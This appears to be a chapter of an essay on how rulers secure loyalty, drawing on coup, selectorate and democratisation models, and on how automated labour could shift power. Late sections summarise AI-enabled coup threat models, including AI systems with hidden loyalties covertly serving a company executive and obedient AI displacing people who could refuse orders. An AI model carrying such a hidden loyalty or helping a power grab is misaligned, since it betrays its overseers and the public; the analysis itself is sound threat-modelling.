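A ruler can't always gain enough power to be safe. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) models a ruler who gets repeated chances to increase his power, but only up to a limit that depends on the circumstances. If that limit leaves his opponents a fair chance of winning a fight, he still has to share the income with them.

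### What a council or a party can do

Most dictatorships have institutions that seem inconvenient for the dictator. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik (2009) found that from 1950 to 1990, between 80 and 90 per cent of dictatorships had at least one political party, and in most years at least 60 per cent had a legislature. Their explanation for these institutions starts from the threat of rebellion by the dictator's backers.

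Suppose each backer gets 10 from a ruler who keeps his word and nothing from one who cheats. A challenger offers each backer 12 to join a rebellion, which succeeds if more than half of them join. A backer who joins gets the 12 even if the rebellion fails, perhaps as a post in exile, but then also loses 20 in punishment. A backer who stays with the ruler gets nothing if the ruler falls. If everyone knows all this, the backers are in a stag hunt, and each should rebel only if enough of the others will.

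Plotting happens in secret, though, so each backer has a slightly different idea of what the challenger is offering. Boix and Svolik use a result from game theory showing that this small uncertainty is enough to determine what everyone does. A backer who is exactly undecided doesn't know whether the others have heard better or worse news, so every turnout from nobody to everybody seems equally likely, and the rebellion seems to have an even chance of success. Staying with an honest ruler is then worth 5 (half of 10), and joining is worth the challenger's offer minus 10 (half of 20), so the two are equal at an offer of 15. If the ruler cheats, staying is worth nothing, and the break-even offer falls to 10.

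An offer of 12 therefore brings down a ruler who cheats but not one who keeps his word. If the ruler grows stronger, so that a rebellion needs four fifths of the backers, the thresholds rise to 24 for an honest ruler and 16 for a cheat. The offer of 12 is now too low to bring down either, so the ruler can cheat without fear of this challenger.

Even backers who can credibly threaten to rebel may do so against an honest ruler after a bad year. If they see only their own pay, they can't tell bad luck from cheating, the same problem Green and Porter's cartel members faced. A council that meets regularly and sees the accounts can tell the difference, which lets the backers rebel only if the ruler has cheated.

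Boix and Svolik found that rulers with such institutions lasted longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns. This could be partly because secure rulers find it easier to tolerate a council. The theory predicts more specifically that rulers will abandon institutions when power shifts in the rulers' favour. Two rough indicators of such shifts, export concentration and the end of the Cold War, were related to the existence of legislatures in the way the theory predicts.

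*Accessing the state* argues that institutions restrain a ruler only when they change who holds power. A council does little to restrain him if its members have no power outside the meeting room. But a backer who becomes a minister gains money, prestige and followers, and may in time become a credible challenger. Jack Paine calls this the threat-enhancing effect of sharing power, and it gives the ruler a reason to refuse to share it.

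Fearon and Francois (2026) come to a similar conclusion about Myanmar, where the generals allowed elections for a time. In their model, constitutional vetoes aren't enough to protect an old elite that gives up formal power. The elite also has to keep control of income that the new government can't take away by changing the law.

### Why a ruler may want a court that can remove him

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argued that a leader should want restraints on his power from the start, not just tolerate them when he has to. He needs people to fight for him now in return for rewards after he has won, when he will no longer need most of them. They have no reason to fight unless something will force him to deliver those rewards.

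In Myerson's example, an island yields 90 units of income a year to whoever rules it. Income is worth 5 per cent less for each year it is delayed. A challenger arrives every five years on average. The side with more captains is more likely to win the battle, and here each side has 30. The danger and effort of each battle are as bad for a captain as losing 5 units of income.

An income of one unit a year until the next challenger arrives is worth 4 units now. A promise of 2.5 a year after a victory is therefore worth 10 to a captain if his side wins, and an even chance of 10 just covers his cost of fighting. Paying thirty captains 2.5 each takes 75 a year and leaves the leader with 15. Once he has won, his position is worth 100, allowing for the chance that he loses a later battle.

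If he keeps the captains' pay for himself, he has all 90 units a year until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 360. He then loses because nobody will fight for him. But 360 is more than 100, so he will cheat, and the captains can work this out before the first battle.

Letting the captains talk to one another isn't enough to make the leader's promise credible. In what Myerson calls a weak court, they learn at once when the leader has cheated one of them, but they can all desert him only when the next challenger comes. By then he has already collected the 360. A strong court can bring him down immediately, so cheating gets him nothing. The captains can believe his promise because keeping it leaves him with 100. In this example, a leader with a weak court could keep an army together only against rivals with about 16 captains or fewer.

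The leader also has to persuade people that others will join. An army of six would have little chance against 30, so each captain would want about 15 units a year to take the risk. The total would be 91 units, more than the island's whole income. So people who might gladly join an army of 30 should refuse to join an army of six, whatever its leader promises.

Myerson's comparison of a single leader with a group of equals is directly relevant to the company, the general and the investor. A single leader can recruit another captain for 2.5 units a year, but equals have to give every new member a full share. Against a leader with 30 captains, the equals would choose to have only 22 members, and by Myerson's formula they would win about 39 per cent of the time. They do better if they pay some supporters less than they pay themselves, but those supporters then need a reason to trust them.

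In Myerson's account, the court acts mainly on a shared expectation. Each captain supports the leader as long as he thinks the others will, and they all know which broken promises would change that. Boix and Svolik doubt that people would risk their lives on this basis. They think a rebellion depends more on who has the power and what each side is offering. I find their view more convincing for a coup against an armed ruler, but Myerson's seems right for a council whose members withdraw support by staying away from a meeting.

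The same fear affects whom powerful people choose as their ruler. Egorov and Sonin cite work by Sergei Guriev and Sonin on oligarchs who would all benefit from a ruler strong enough to stop them fighting one another. The oligarchs often choose a weak ruler anyway, because a strong one could take their property.

### How cheaply a ruler can buy loyalty

In Myerson's example, a ruler can't easily replace his captains. If he could, he would pay them less. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors built a general theory on this point in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, the selectorate is everyone who has some part in choosing the leader, and the leader needs the support of a certain number of them to stay in power. In an election with universal suffrage, the selectorate is all the voters, and the leader may need half of them. In a military regime, it might be a thousand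 officers, of whom the leader needs ten.

A challenger can offer these ten a lot of money to change sides, but after winning he may choose a different ten. As Egorov and Sonin summarise the theory, backers stay with the current ruler because they aren't sure of a place under the next one. A challenger has to pay extra to make up for that risk.

In a simplified version, the general has 60 units a year, needs ten backers and pays each of them x a year. A challenger could promise the ten all 60 units in his first year, or 6 each. After that, the challenger would pick ten permanent backers at random from the pool and pay them x a year as well. With a δ of 0.9, staying loyal is worth 10x to a backer. Changing sides is worth 6, plus 9x multiplied by the chance of being picked. The general has to pay just enough to make the two equal.

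| People in the pool | Chance of being picked | Pay for all ten backers | What the general keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 6.1 | 53.9 |
| 100 | 10% | 6.6 | 53.4 |
| 20 | 50% | 10.9 | 49.1 |
| 11 | 91% | 33.0 | 27.0 |
| 10 | 100% | 60.0 | 0 |

Once the general has a few possible replacements for every backer, adding more people to the pool saves him very little. He is in danger when he depends on a handful of people whom nobody can replace.

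The number of backers affects what a ruler spends money on. One unit of money split among ten backers gives each of them 0.1, while the same unit split among 10,000 gives each 0.0001. If that unit could instead pay for a clinic worth 0.001 to everyone in the country, the ten would much rather have the cash, but the 10,000 would prefer the clinic, which is worth ten times as much as the cash to each of them. The theory therefore predicts that leaders who need many backers will provide more public goods, even if they are no kinder than other leaders.

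In the table, the general can keep his backers loyal for little pay partly because they expect him to last. If he falls ill and they value next year's pay from him at only half of this year's, the cost of keeping ten backers from a pool of 1,000 rises from about 6 units to about 30. Choosing a successor could reassure them, but they may also rally around the successor to remove the general. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, point out that a new dictator often has great power over his predecessor's fate, so a ruler has to be very sure of his heir. They list Egypt, Libya, Tunisia, Yemen and Zimbabwe among the countries where ageing rulers delayed delegating power and their succession plans then failed.

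Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone disputed the evidence for selectorate theory in 2008. They argued that Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors had not properly separated the effect of coalition size from the effects of democracy in general. Democracies have large winning coalitions, but they also have free newspapers and independent courts, which might explain their better public services. Before controlling for democracy, the original analysis had removed from its measure of democracy everything that coalition size could account for. Clarke and Stone objected that this credited coalition size with anything the two had in common. Most of the results they re-examined did not hold when they controlled for democracy in a more ordinary way.

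In their reply, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors accepted the criticism of the method and ran new tests that controlled for other elements of democracy. Coalition size still predicted most of the public goods and private benefits they examined. But their index of coalition size is based partly on how openly a country chooses its leaders, which is close to what people usually mean by democracy. The arithmetic of replaceable backers doesn't depend on this dispute, but it is less certain whether that arithmetic explains most of the difference between countries.

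### Joining the side that will win

In the table, the ruler falls as soon as a backer changes sides, but in a real coup most officers have to choose a side before the outcome is clear. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that coups are coordination games, in which soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Their opinion of the ruler may matter less than what they expect other soldiers to do.

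Suppose an officer values siding with the ruler at 10 if the ruler wins, siding with the plotters at 8 if they win, and siding with the loser at 0. He prefers the ruler, but he should join the plotters if he thinks their chance of winning is above 10/18, or about 56 per cent. If enough officers reason like this, a ruler most of them prefer can lose the whole army in a day, and an unpopular ruler can survive because nobody expects him to fall.

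This makes coups hard to predict. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. A doctoral thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, gives 245 removals by coup up to 2024 from the same data, or a little over three a year. Another dataset, Archigos, has only about 145 irregular exits of any kind from 1945 to 2015, more than half of them coups, so the totals depend heavily on what researchers count.

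These figures don't justify setting p at one half for every general. Plotters usually act only when they think their chances are good, and the many officers who never tried would presumably have done worse. The count also misses plots that the police broke up before anything happened.

Pay seems to matter as well. Egorov and Sonin cite Gabriel Leon's finding that coups are more likely in countries that spend a smaller share of national income on their armed forces. We would expect this from the condition in the previous section, since an army with a small share has less to lose. But rulers may also keep armies poor because they already distrust them. Other rewards can be modest. Archival records suggest that the Soviet leadership gave cars, which were scarce, to mid-level officials largely to secure their loyalty.

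Officers who are good at their jobs may also be good at judging when to change sides. Egorov and Sonin give this as a reason dictators surround themselves with loyal but incompetent people. The ruler is then safer from a coup but gets worse advice, and may not hear about a threat from outside until it is too late.

### Who gets a seat in African cabinets

In a 2015 study of the ethnicity of African cabinet ministers since independence, Patrick Francois, Ilia Rainer and Francesco Trebbi found large ruling coalitions in which ethnic groups held posts roughly in proportion to their share of the population. This was true even of the most powerful ministries. Riker's principle and selectorate theory both suggest that a ruler will instead share power with as few people as he can. Africa might seem a likely place for that to happen, because it had many ethnic groups, frequent coups and few courts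 able to restrain a president.

They explained it by the threats a president faces. Groups outside the government may start a revolution, and groups inside it may attempt a coup, so a president who wants to survive has to include most large groups without making any insider too strong. The condition from the previous section gives a rough idea of why the shares might be proportional. If a group with a fifth of the population would have about a one-in-five chance of taking power, it needs about a fifth of the benefits to stay loyal.

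Andrea Newson and Trebbi later found similar results and concluded that the evidence is clearly against winner-takes-all contests, in China as well as sub-Saharan Africa. In their March 2026 survey, Egorov and Sonin think this fits the model of coalitions without binding promises, where the ruling group is often larger than it needs to be. But it fits only loosely, because that model predicts which members stay and assumes that income follows power.

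A seat in the cabinet is also an imperfect measure of power. A minister may have a large budget or only a car and a title, and the president can replace him with someone else from the same group. In selectorate terms, the president could include every group in the cabinet and still give each minister little for his support. Gerard Padró i Miquel has shown that a ruler can even exploit his own supporters, because they fear that a ruler from another group would treat them worse. Broad cabinets are good evidence against the idea that rulers exclude everyone they can, but weaker evidence of how much of the income each group gets.

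### Why insiders seldom turn to the public

A backer who loses the contest inside the regime could appeal to the people outside it. Egorov and Sonin offer a small model of why this is rare. Several politicians could each become ruler, a post that brings income and prestige. If they choose the ruler among themselves, each has an equal chance of getting both. If one of them calls an open election, they compete by promising voters more and more of the income until none is left, and the winner keeps only the prestige.

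If power brings an income of 60 and prestige worth 10, three insiders who settle privately who rules can each expect a third of 70, or about 23. An open election gives the winner only 10. With eight insiders, the private arrangement is worth less than 9 to each, so one of them may call an election. One of three insiders may also do so if the income falls from 60 to 15, because each can then expect only a third of 25, or about 8. Egorov and Sonin suggest the example of Mexico in the 1990s, where one-party rule gave way to competitive elections while oil prices were collapsing.

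Daniel Treisman's study of democratisation since 1800 found that mistakes by those in power played a part in more than two thirds of cases. Some rulers called elections they wrongly expected to win, and others started wars they went on to lose.

The model also assumes that politicians keep their promises to voters once in office. Voters have less reason to believe a promise from someone who has helped run a dictatorship, so an insider has a harder time winning them over even when he would gladly share the income.

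## How automated labour changes the bargain with everyone outside the group

Insiders seldom appeal to the public, but people outside a ruling group can still strike, riot or rebel, and the group has to respond. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled three responses: paying people to stay quiet, holding them down by force, and giving them the vote. Automated labour changes how much the group must spend or give up for each.

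### When a revolt pays

In *Institutional Change and Democratization*, Acemoglu (2019) gives a simple version of the model. The elite receives a share θ of national income. A revolt always succeeds and lets the citizens divide all income among themselves, but it permanently destroys a share μ of output. The citizens have 1 − θ of the original income if they don't revolt and 1 − μ if they do, so revolting makes them better off when θ is greater than μ.

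In the invented country, the takeover raises θ from 0.3 to 0.75, because the company, the general and the investor then have 60 of the remaining 80 units. If a revolt would destroy half of all output, the outsiders have no reason to revolt before the takeover but do afterwards, because revolting would then give them 40 units a year instead of 20.

The model treats millions of people as one actor, although Olson showed how hard it is for so many people to act together. Acemoglu allows for this by letting μ vary. In most years people can't organise, and μ is so high that nobody tries. Occasionally something makes organising easier, and μ falls enough to make the threat real for a while.

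### Why an elite might share power

Suppose a dangerous year comes once in ten years on average, everyone has a δ of 0.9, and taxes can move at most 30 units a year from the three to the outsiders before they do more harm than good. If a dangerous year has just begun, and the three pay 30 units now and in every later dangerous year but nothing in quiet years, the payments are worth the same to the outsiders as a steady 5.7 units a year. The outsiders would have the equivalent of 25.7, less than the 40 they could get by revolting. Such payments would be enough only if more than six years in ten were dangerous.

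The vote lasts after the threat of revolt has passed. If the outsiders can set taxes, they will take the 30 units every year and have 50, so they no longer want to revolt. The three keep 30, which is better than losing everything. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, therefore treat the vote as a commitment that makes future redistribution believable by changing who decides on it.

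A promise can also be believable without the vote if the outsiders will punish a broken one, as members of a cartel do. Acemoglu also works out this case, in which the outsiders revolt in the next dangerous year if the three stop paying. In this example, the three could credibly promise up to about 28 units in every quiet year, which is enough to prevent a revolt. But if only one year in a hundred is dangerous, they can credibly promise at most about 5 units in each quiet year, because they will probably have a long time to enjoy the money before anyone can punish them.

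The three can also use force. If they would lose 30 units a year by giving people the vote and 35 on average by repressing them, they will give people the vote. If they would lose only 10 through repression, they will repress them. Higher inequality makes repression more attractive, because a poor majority would tax a very rich elite more heavily. So in the model, democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality. Citizens don't threaten to revolt when inequality is low, and the elite prefers repression when it is very high.

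The elite may also take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast Britain, which extended voting rights in steps from 1832 to 1928 without a reversal, with Argentina, where universal male suffrage took effect in 1912 and coups followed in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

A small concession can even provoke the revolt it was meant to prevent. *Democratization or repression?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) assumes that citizens don't know how strong the regime is. Suppose a successful revolt would gain them 20, a failed one would cost them 10, and the regime offers them 8. They will still revolt if they think there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the regime is too weak to stop them, and the offer itself may convince them that the regime is that weak. The paper cites Tocqueville's view that Louis XVI made this mistake when he called the Estates-General in 1789. A regime with untested automated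 police might face the same doubts about its strength.

### Jobs first or police first

Automation can raise θ by moving income from workers to the owners of machines, which gives outsiders more reason to revolt. But it can also take away their ability to apply pressure. A one-week general strike stops about 2 per cent of a year's output when people do all the work, but about 0.2 per cent when machines do nine tenths of it. Automated policing can also make a revolt less likely to succeed.

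Acemoglu's simple condition doesn't account for the possibility that a revolt fails, so the table below adds a chance of success. The table assumes that output is 100, a revolt destroys half of it, and a failed revolt leaves the outsiders with nothing.

| | Outsiders' income now | Chance that a revolt succeeds | Average income from revolting | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 70% | 35 | No |
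| Jobs go first | 25 | 70% | 35 | Yes |
| Policing changes first | 60 | 20% | 10 | No |
| Both have changed | 25 | 20% | 10 | No |

If automation replaces jobs before it changes policing, the outsiders could gain by revolting for a period, and the elite has good reason to offer them something lasting, such as the vote. If policing changes first, that period never comes, and the elite has to leave the outsiders only as much as they could expect from a revolt: 35 units when a revolt has a 70 per cent chance of success, 10 when it has a 20 per cent chance, and 1 when it has a 2 per cent chance.

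The outsiders may see this coming. If they expect to have 60 units this year but only 10 a year from then on, waiting is worth 150 to them at a δ of 0.9. Revolting now is worth 350, so it is the better choice even though they are still well off. The general attacks for the same reason, because the company is about to become too strong for him. Both sides would be better off with a guarantee that people could rely on, but it would have to hold even after the outsiders lost the power they had used to win it.

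The early stages of automation may also make revolts more likely to succeed. Peter Turchin, who studies why states break down, points out that the number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960 without political trouble, because horses lack the social power that people have, especially educated people. He argues that revolutions need leaders from the edges of the elite, and that AI threatens the work of such people. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained as lawyers, and the number of lawyers per thousand people in the United States rose from 1.5 in 1970 to 4 in 2010. He expects the shock to last perhaps a decade. His account is a reason to doubt that people will lose their jobs quietly, but it doesn't establish whether a revolt would succeed against much better policing.

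In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) expects the concentration of wealth and influence in the United States to make AI's harms worse than they would have been in the 1950s or 1960s, unless AI itself provokes a backlash against the oligarchy.

### Did fear of revolt win people the vote?

In 1830 and 1831, farm labourers across the English countryside rioted over low pay and often broke the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Only 344,000 people could vote at the time. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted these Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and found that voters who had seen the violence up close were more likely to elect politicians who favoured reform. In 1832, Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which widened the electorate.

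That fits the model well, although the riots probably weren't the only influence. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) studies how members of the House of Commons voted on reform in March 1831 and gives weight to peaceful agitation and mass support.

Aidt, Leon and colleagues conclude in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats also led to pre-emptive reform outside Britain, both elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. For Africa, they used droughts, which can cause riots but are outside politicians' control. Droughts raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points through their effect on riots, according to Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015). But a drought also empties the treasury, so some of these governments may have reformed because they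 had run out of money to pay their backers.

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered a rival explanation in 2004, in which a divided elite widens the vote for its own benefit. Suppose only ten people can vote, and a politician has 60 units to spend. He can win by giving 10 units each to six of them. The same money could build a waterworks worth 8 to everyone, but the favoured six prefer their 10. Before the voters know who will be favoured, each expects only 6 on average and would rather have the waterworks. If a thousand people can vote, splitting the money among a bare majority gives each of them about 0.12, so a politician who promises the waterworks wins. The original ten therefore have a reason to let more people vote, even if nobody is threatening them. Lizzeri and Persico applied this to nineteenth-century Britain, where growing towns badly needed clean water and sewers.

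Acemoglu mentions a third account, by Oded Galor and Omer Moav, in which the elite extended the vote as part of a profitable investment in educated workers.

Some of these explanations would survive automation better than others. The investment motive disappears if owners no longer need educated workers. Fear of revolt depends on the police. Lizzeri and Persico's motive could last longer, since the company and the investor might still want clean air and protection from epidemics, but only as long as the rich can't buy these things for themselves.

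### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on AI and protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and three co-authors. They matched records of protests in China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems, and found that these governments bought more of them after unrest. To test whether the systems reduced protest, they used the weather, because people protest less when it is bad. Good weather increased protests less in places that had bought more of the technology.

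The firms that won these contracts went on to develop more software for both government and private customers. So unrest created demand for the technology, and the resulting contracts helped improve it.

This is evidence that one kind of AI lowered the chance of protest in a state that already had a large police force and tight control of the media. The cameras identified people, but human officers still had to question or arrest them. How far a government could replace those officers with automated forces depends on whether those forces would obey it.

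### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits and can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. A state that depends on its citizens' work gains by building schools and courts. Once AI does the work, that spending no longer brings a return, so rulers lose much of their reason to continue it. Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have poorer citizens and worse government than countries with more varied economies.

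Researchers dispute whether oil makes countries less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that such comparisons may mislead, because a badly governed country may fail to develop any industry except oil. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from before they had any oil, and found that growing dependence on it did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross then argued that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil industry from foreign companies and started to keep most of the revenue.

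If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who collects the money. AI profits that stay with the company would reduce a government's dependence on its taxpayers less than profits the government could tax heavily or seize. But they would make the company a more powerful partner or rival.

Rulers with similar oil income have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to only 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as we would expect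 from Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring. A ruler who pays for hospitals out of fear can stop when the fear goes away, and they expect AI to help rulers spot nearly every serious threat. They put more trust in institutions that are already in place. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

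### Losing influence without a takeover

Drago and Laine describe powerful actors who know what they are doing, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if nobody seeks power. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so the economy largely has to serve people. As companies replace workers with AI to keep up with competitors, people earn less, spend less and have less influence over what the economy produces.

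Much the same could happen to governments. They are restrained partly because officials can refuse orders and soldiers belong to the population they police. Automating an office or unit removes some of that restraint, and each government has reason to automate because its rivals are doing so. Elections might continue while politicians left most decisions to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but decide little, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

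The same argument applies to the coalition itself. If the company's directors can't follow what their systems are doing, they may give up control too, which would leave power with nobody rather than with a few people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose influence. Turchin's unemployed graduates are one reason to question that assumption, because a country with mass unemployment and riots might tax, restrict or break the machines long before they could do everyone's work.

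### How far replacement has come

Automation had not displaced workers on a large scale by late 2026. However, *No Widespread Displacement*, a study published that August by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This is consistent with Drago and Laine's prediction that companies would begin by hiring fewer junior staff, but it doesn't show that more senior jobs will follow.

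More companies were using AI than were profiting from it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey reported that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit was still 37 per cent. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and David Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent.

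These countries are still close to the first row of the earlier table. A general strike would be very expensive, and governments depend on income from people's work. This could change quickly, but for now outsiders still have most of the bargaining power that their labour gives them.

### What people have besides their labour

Votes, laws and property rights can protect people who produce little or nothing. Many governments spend a great deal on pensioners, who do little paid work, largely because pensioners vote. Courts protect the fortunes of heirs who have never had a job. A democracy that already has these protections when labour is automated has a better chance of protecting people whose work is no longer needed than a dictatorship that has to create them.

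The comparison with pensioners is weaker than it looks. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and their votes count because officials, soldiers and judges respect the result. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people make, interpret and enforce laws. If machines enforced them instead, votes would count only as long as whoever controlled the machines was willing to accept losing.

Shared ownership would address the loss of wages more directly. Drago and Laine put Norway's oil fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. A fund of that size per person, invested in AI and paying out 3 per cent a year, would give each person about $9,000 annually. When citizens own productive assets, θ also falls, and with it the gain from revolting. But a state fund belongs in practice to whoever controls the state. Shares in people's own names are harder to take quietly because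 each owner would notice, though owners still need a court that will protect them.

Norms may matter more than the models imply, since the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model cares only about its income. Real rulers may also care about their reputation, their religion or their children's good opinion, and these motives don't disappear when workers lose their jobs. But such motives are hard to measure, and people who feel them less strongly may have an advantage in gaining power.

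### Cheap to support, easy to cut off

Growth could greatly reduce the share of income needed to maintain the outsiders' standard of living. Before the takeover, they had 70 of the country's 100 units of income. If output grows tenfold, giving them the same 70 units would take only 7 per cent of all income. Output would take about 78 years to grow that much at 3 per cent a year, and less than 13 years at 20 per cent.

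*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under ten years, and with it enough wealth to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. A century of 3 per cent growth multiplies output by about 19, which would make the 70 units 3.6 per cent of the total. If the elite values income by its square root, as in the earlier calculation of diminishing returns, giving up 3.6 per cent would lower the value of its income by less than 2 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for giving up 70 of the original 100 units. So an elite with even slight concern for other people, or slight fear of them, might give up enough to keep everyone comfortable.

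This assumes that the cost of living doesn't rise with output. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If these resources became so expensive that the same standard of living cost ten times as much, supporting the outsiders would take 36 per cent of income again.

The elite can easily withdraw its support for everyone else, even if that support is cheap to provide. The original takeover reduced the country's output by a fifth because people worked less. If machines do all the work, cutting people off doesn't reduce output, and the elite saves whatever it was paying them. The paper that predicts such abundance also lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI among the main dangers.

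The less often people outside the group can threaten the three, the less the three can credibly promise them. If outsiders can never threaten them again, the three may still pay, but nobody can force them to continue. An heir or a new partner who disagreed with the payments could stop them the following year.

### Rules that tell people when to resist

Even people who could stop a ruler by acting together may disagree about when to do it. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Weingast, 1997) models a ruler who faces two groups of citizens. If both resist, he has to back down, but he can abuse one group as long as the other doesn't resist.

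Suppose the ruler takes 10 units from the first group, and each group would lose 2 by resisting. The second group has lost nothing, so it would be 2 units better off this year if it didn't help. But if it helps, it can expect help in return. If the ruler would otherwise take 10 units from it in one year out of five, that protection is worth 2 units a year. With a δ of 0.9, the protection is worth 18 units from next year on, far more than the 2 the group would lose by helping now.

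For this to work, both groups have to recognise the same act as an abuse. If the ruler closes a newspaper, its readers may be outraged while the other group thinks the paper deserved it. When a ruler breaks a clear rule that both sides have agreed on, such as a limit of two terms in office, everyone can see at the same moment that the ruler has gone too far. Weingast used the example of England in the 1680s. The Stuart kings had got away with abuses against their Whig opponents while the Tories supported the crown. When James II turned on the Tories too, the two parties joined to remove him and then wrote down what a king could not do.

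Such a rule would help the outsiders in the invented country only while their resistance still had some force and they stood to gain more from it than they lost. If automated policing increased what the second group loses by resisting from 2 units to 20, the group would not resist, because the protection it could expect in return is worth only 18.

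## How automated labour changes the bargain inside the group

Automated police would give the general less to fear from the public. They would also reduce his need for the officers who now command the police, and perhaps for the company and the investor. His partners can likewise consider whether they still need him.

### Fewer people to persuade

Forethought, a research institute that studies advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in 2025. The paper describes three ways AI that surpasses human experts could free a leader from needing soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.

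An institution could openly replace its staff with AI systems that obey its leader. Leaders may want such systems for everyday reasons rather than to seize power, and a head of state could argue that military robots should simply obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson and his co-authors expect strong pressure to make the systems follow the law as well. But in a constitutional crisis people disagree about what the law requires, and a government that fears war may not wait for them to agree.

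AI systems could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while really serving someone else, most likely an executive of the company that makes them. In April 2025, "AI-Enabled Coups" judged that it would be very hard to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing, but expected this to get easier as AI took over more of the development work.

A few people could have exclusive access to the best AI systems. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies will use their most advanced AI internally first and may never release some of it. A company could therefore gain a great deal of power before anyone outside noticed.

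Automated labour leaves a leader with fewer people to persuade. Suppose a plot needs 50 officers, each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, and one report is enough to stop it. The plot then has about an 8 per cent chance of going ahead. If it needs only five people, the chance is about 77 per cent. Real officers don't decide independently, since each watches what the others do, but a smaller group still has fewer people who could report the plot.

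Coup leaders still need other people after they take power. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where a military government eventually returned power because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it ran the country. With sufficiently powerful AI, he argued, such a government might replace the people who wouldn't cooperate. It might also replace the people who had helped it. Forethought warns that a coup leader could later do without even their closest allies, which gives those allies a good reason not to help in the first place.

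### Backers who are hard to replace

Needing fewer backers doesn't necessarily save a ruler money. In the earlier calculation, the general paid about 6 units a year in total to keep ten backers from a pool of 1,000. If he needed only two, they would cost him about the same, because a challenger could offer each of them five times as much.

How easily he can replace them matters more. Suppose automation replaces the ten officers with three engineers, and only four people in the country understand the systems well enough to do the job. Each engineer then has a three-in-four chance of a permanent place under a challenger, and their loyalty costs the general about 18 units a year. If only those three could do the work, it would cost him all 60. The cost would fall back to about 6 if many people learned the job, and to nothing if AI systems could do it too.

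A half-automated regime may therefore depend heavily on a few specialists. AI companies have been in much the same position.

### How OpenAI's staff overruled its board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, because it thought he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

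The threat was believable because the staff would have lost little by leaving. The letter said that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised them all jobs (Maginative, *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*). Google's DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI companies were also trying to recruit them (Financial Express, *‘My concern with Sam was…’*).

These offers made it safer to sign early, because an employee could still expect a job at Microsoft if the letter failed. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that about 500 people signed at first. It also reported that several employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and their bargaining power did come from the company's dependence on them.

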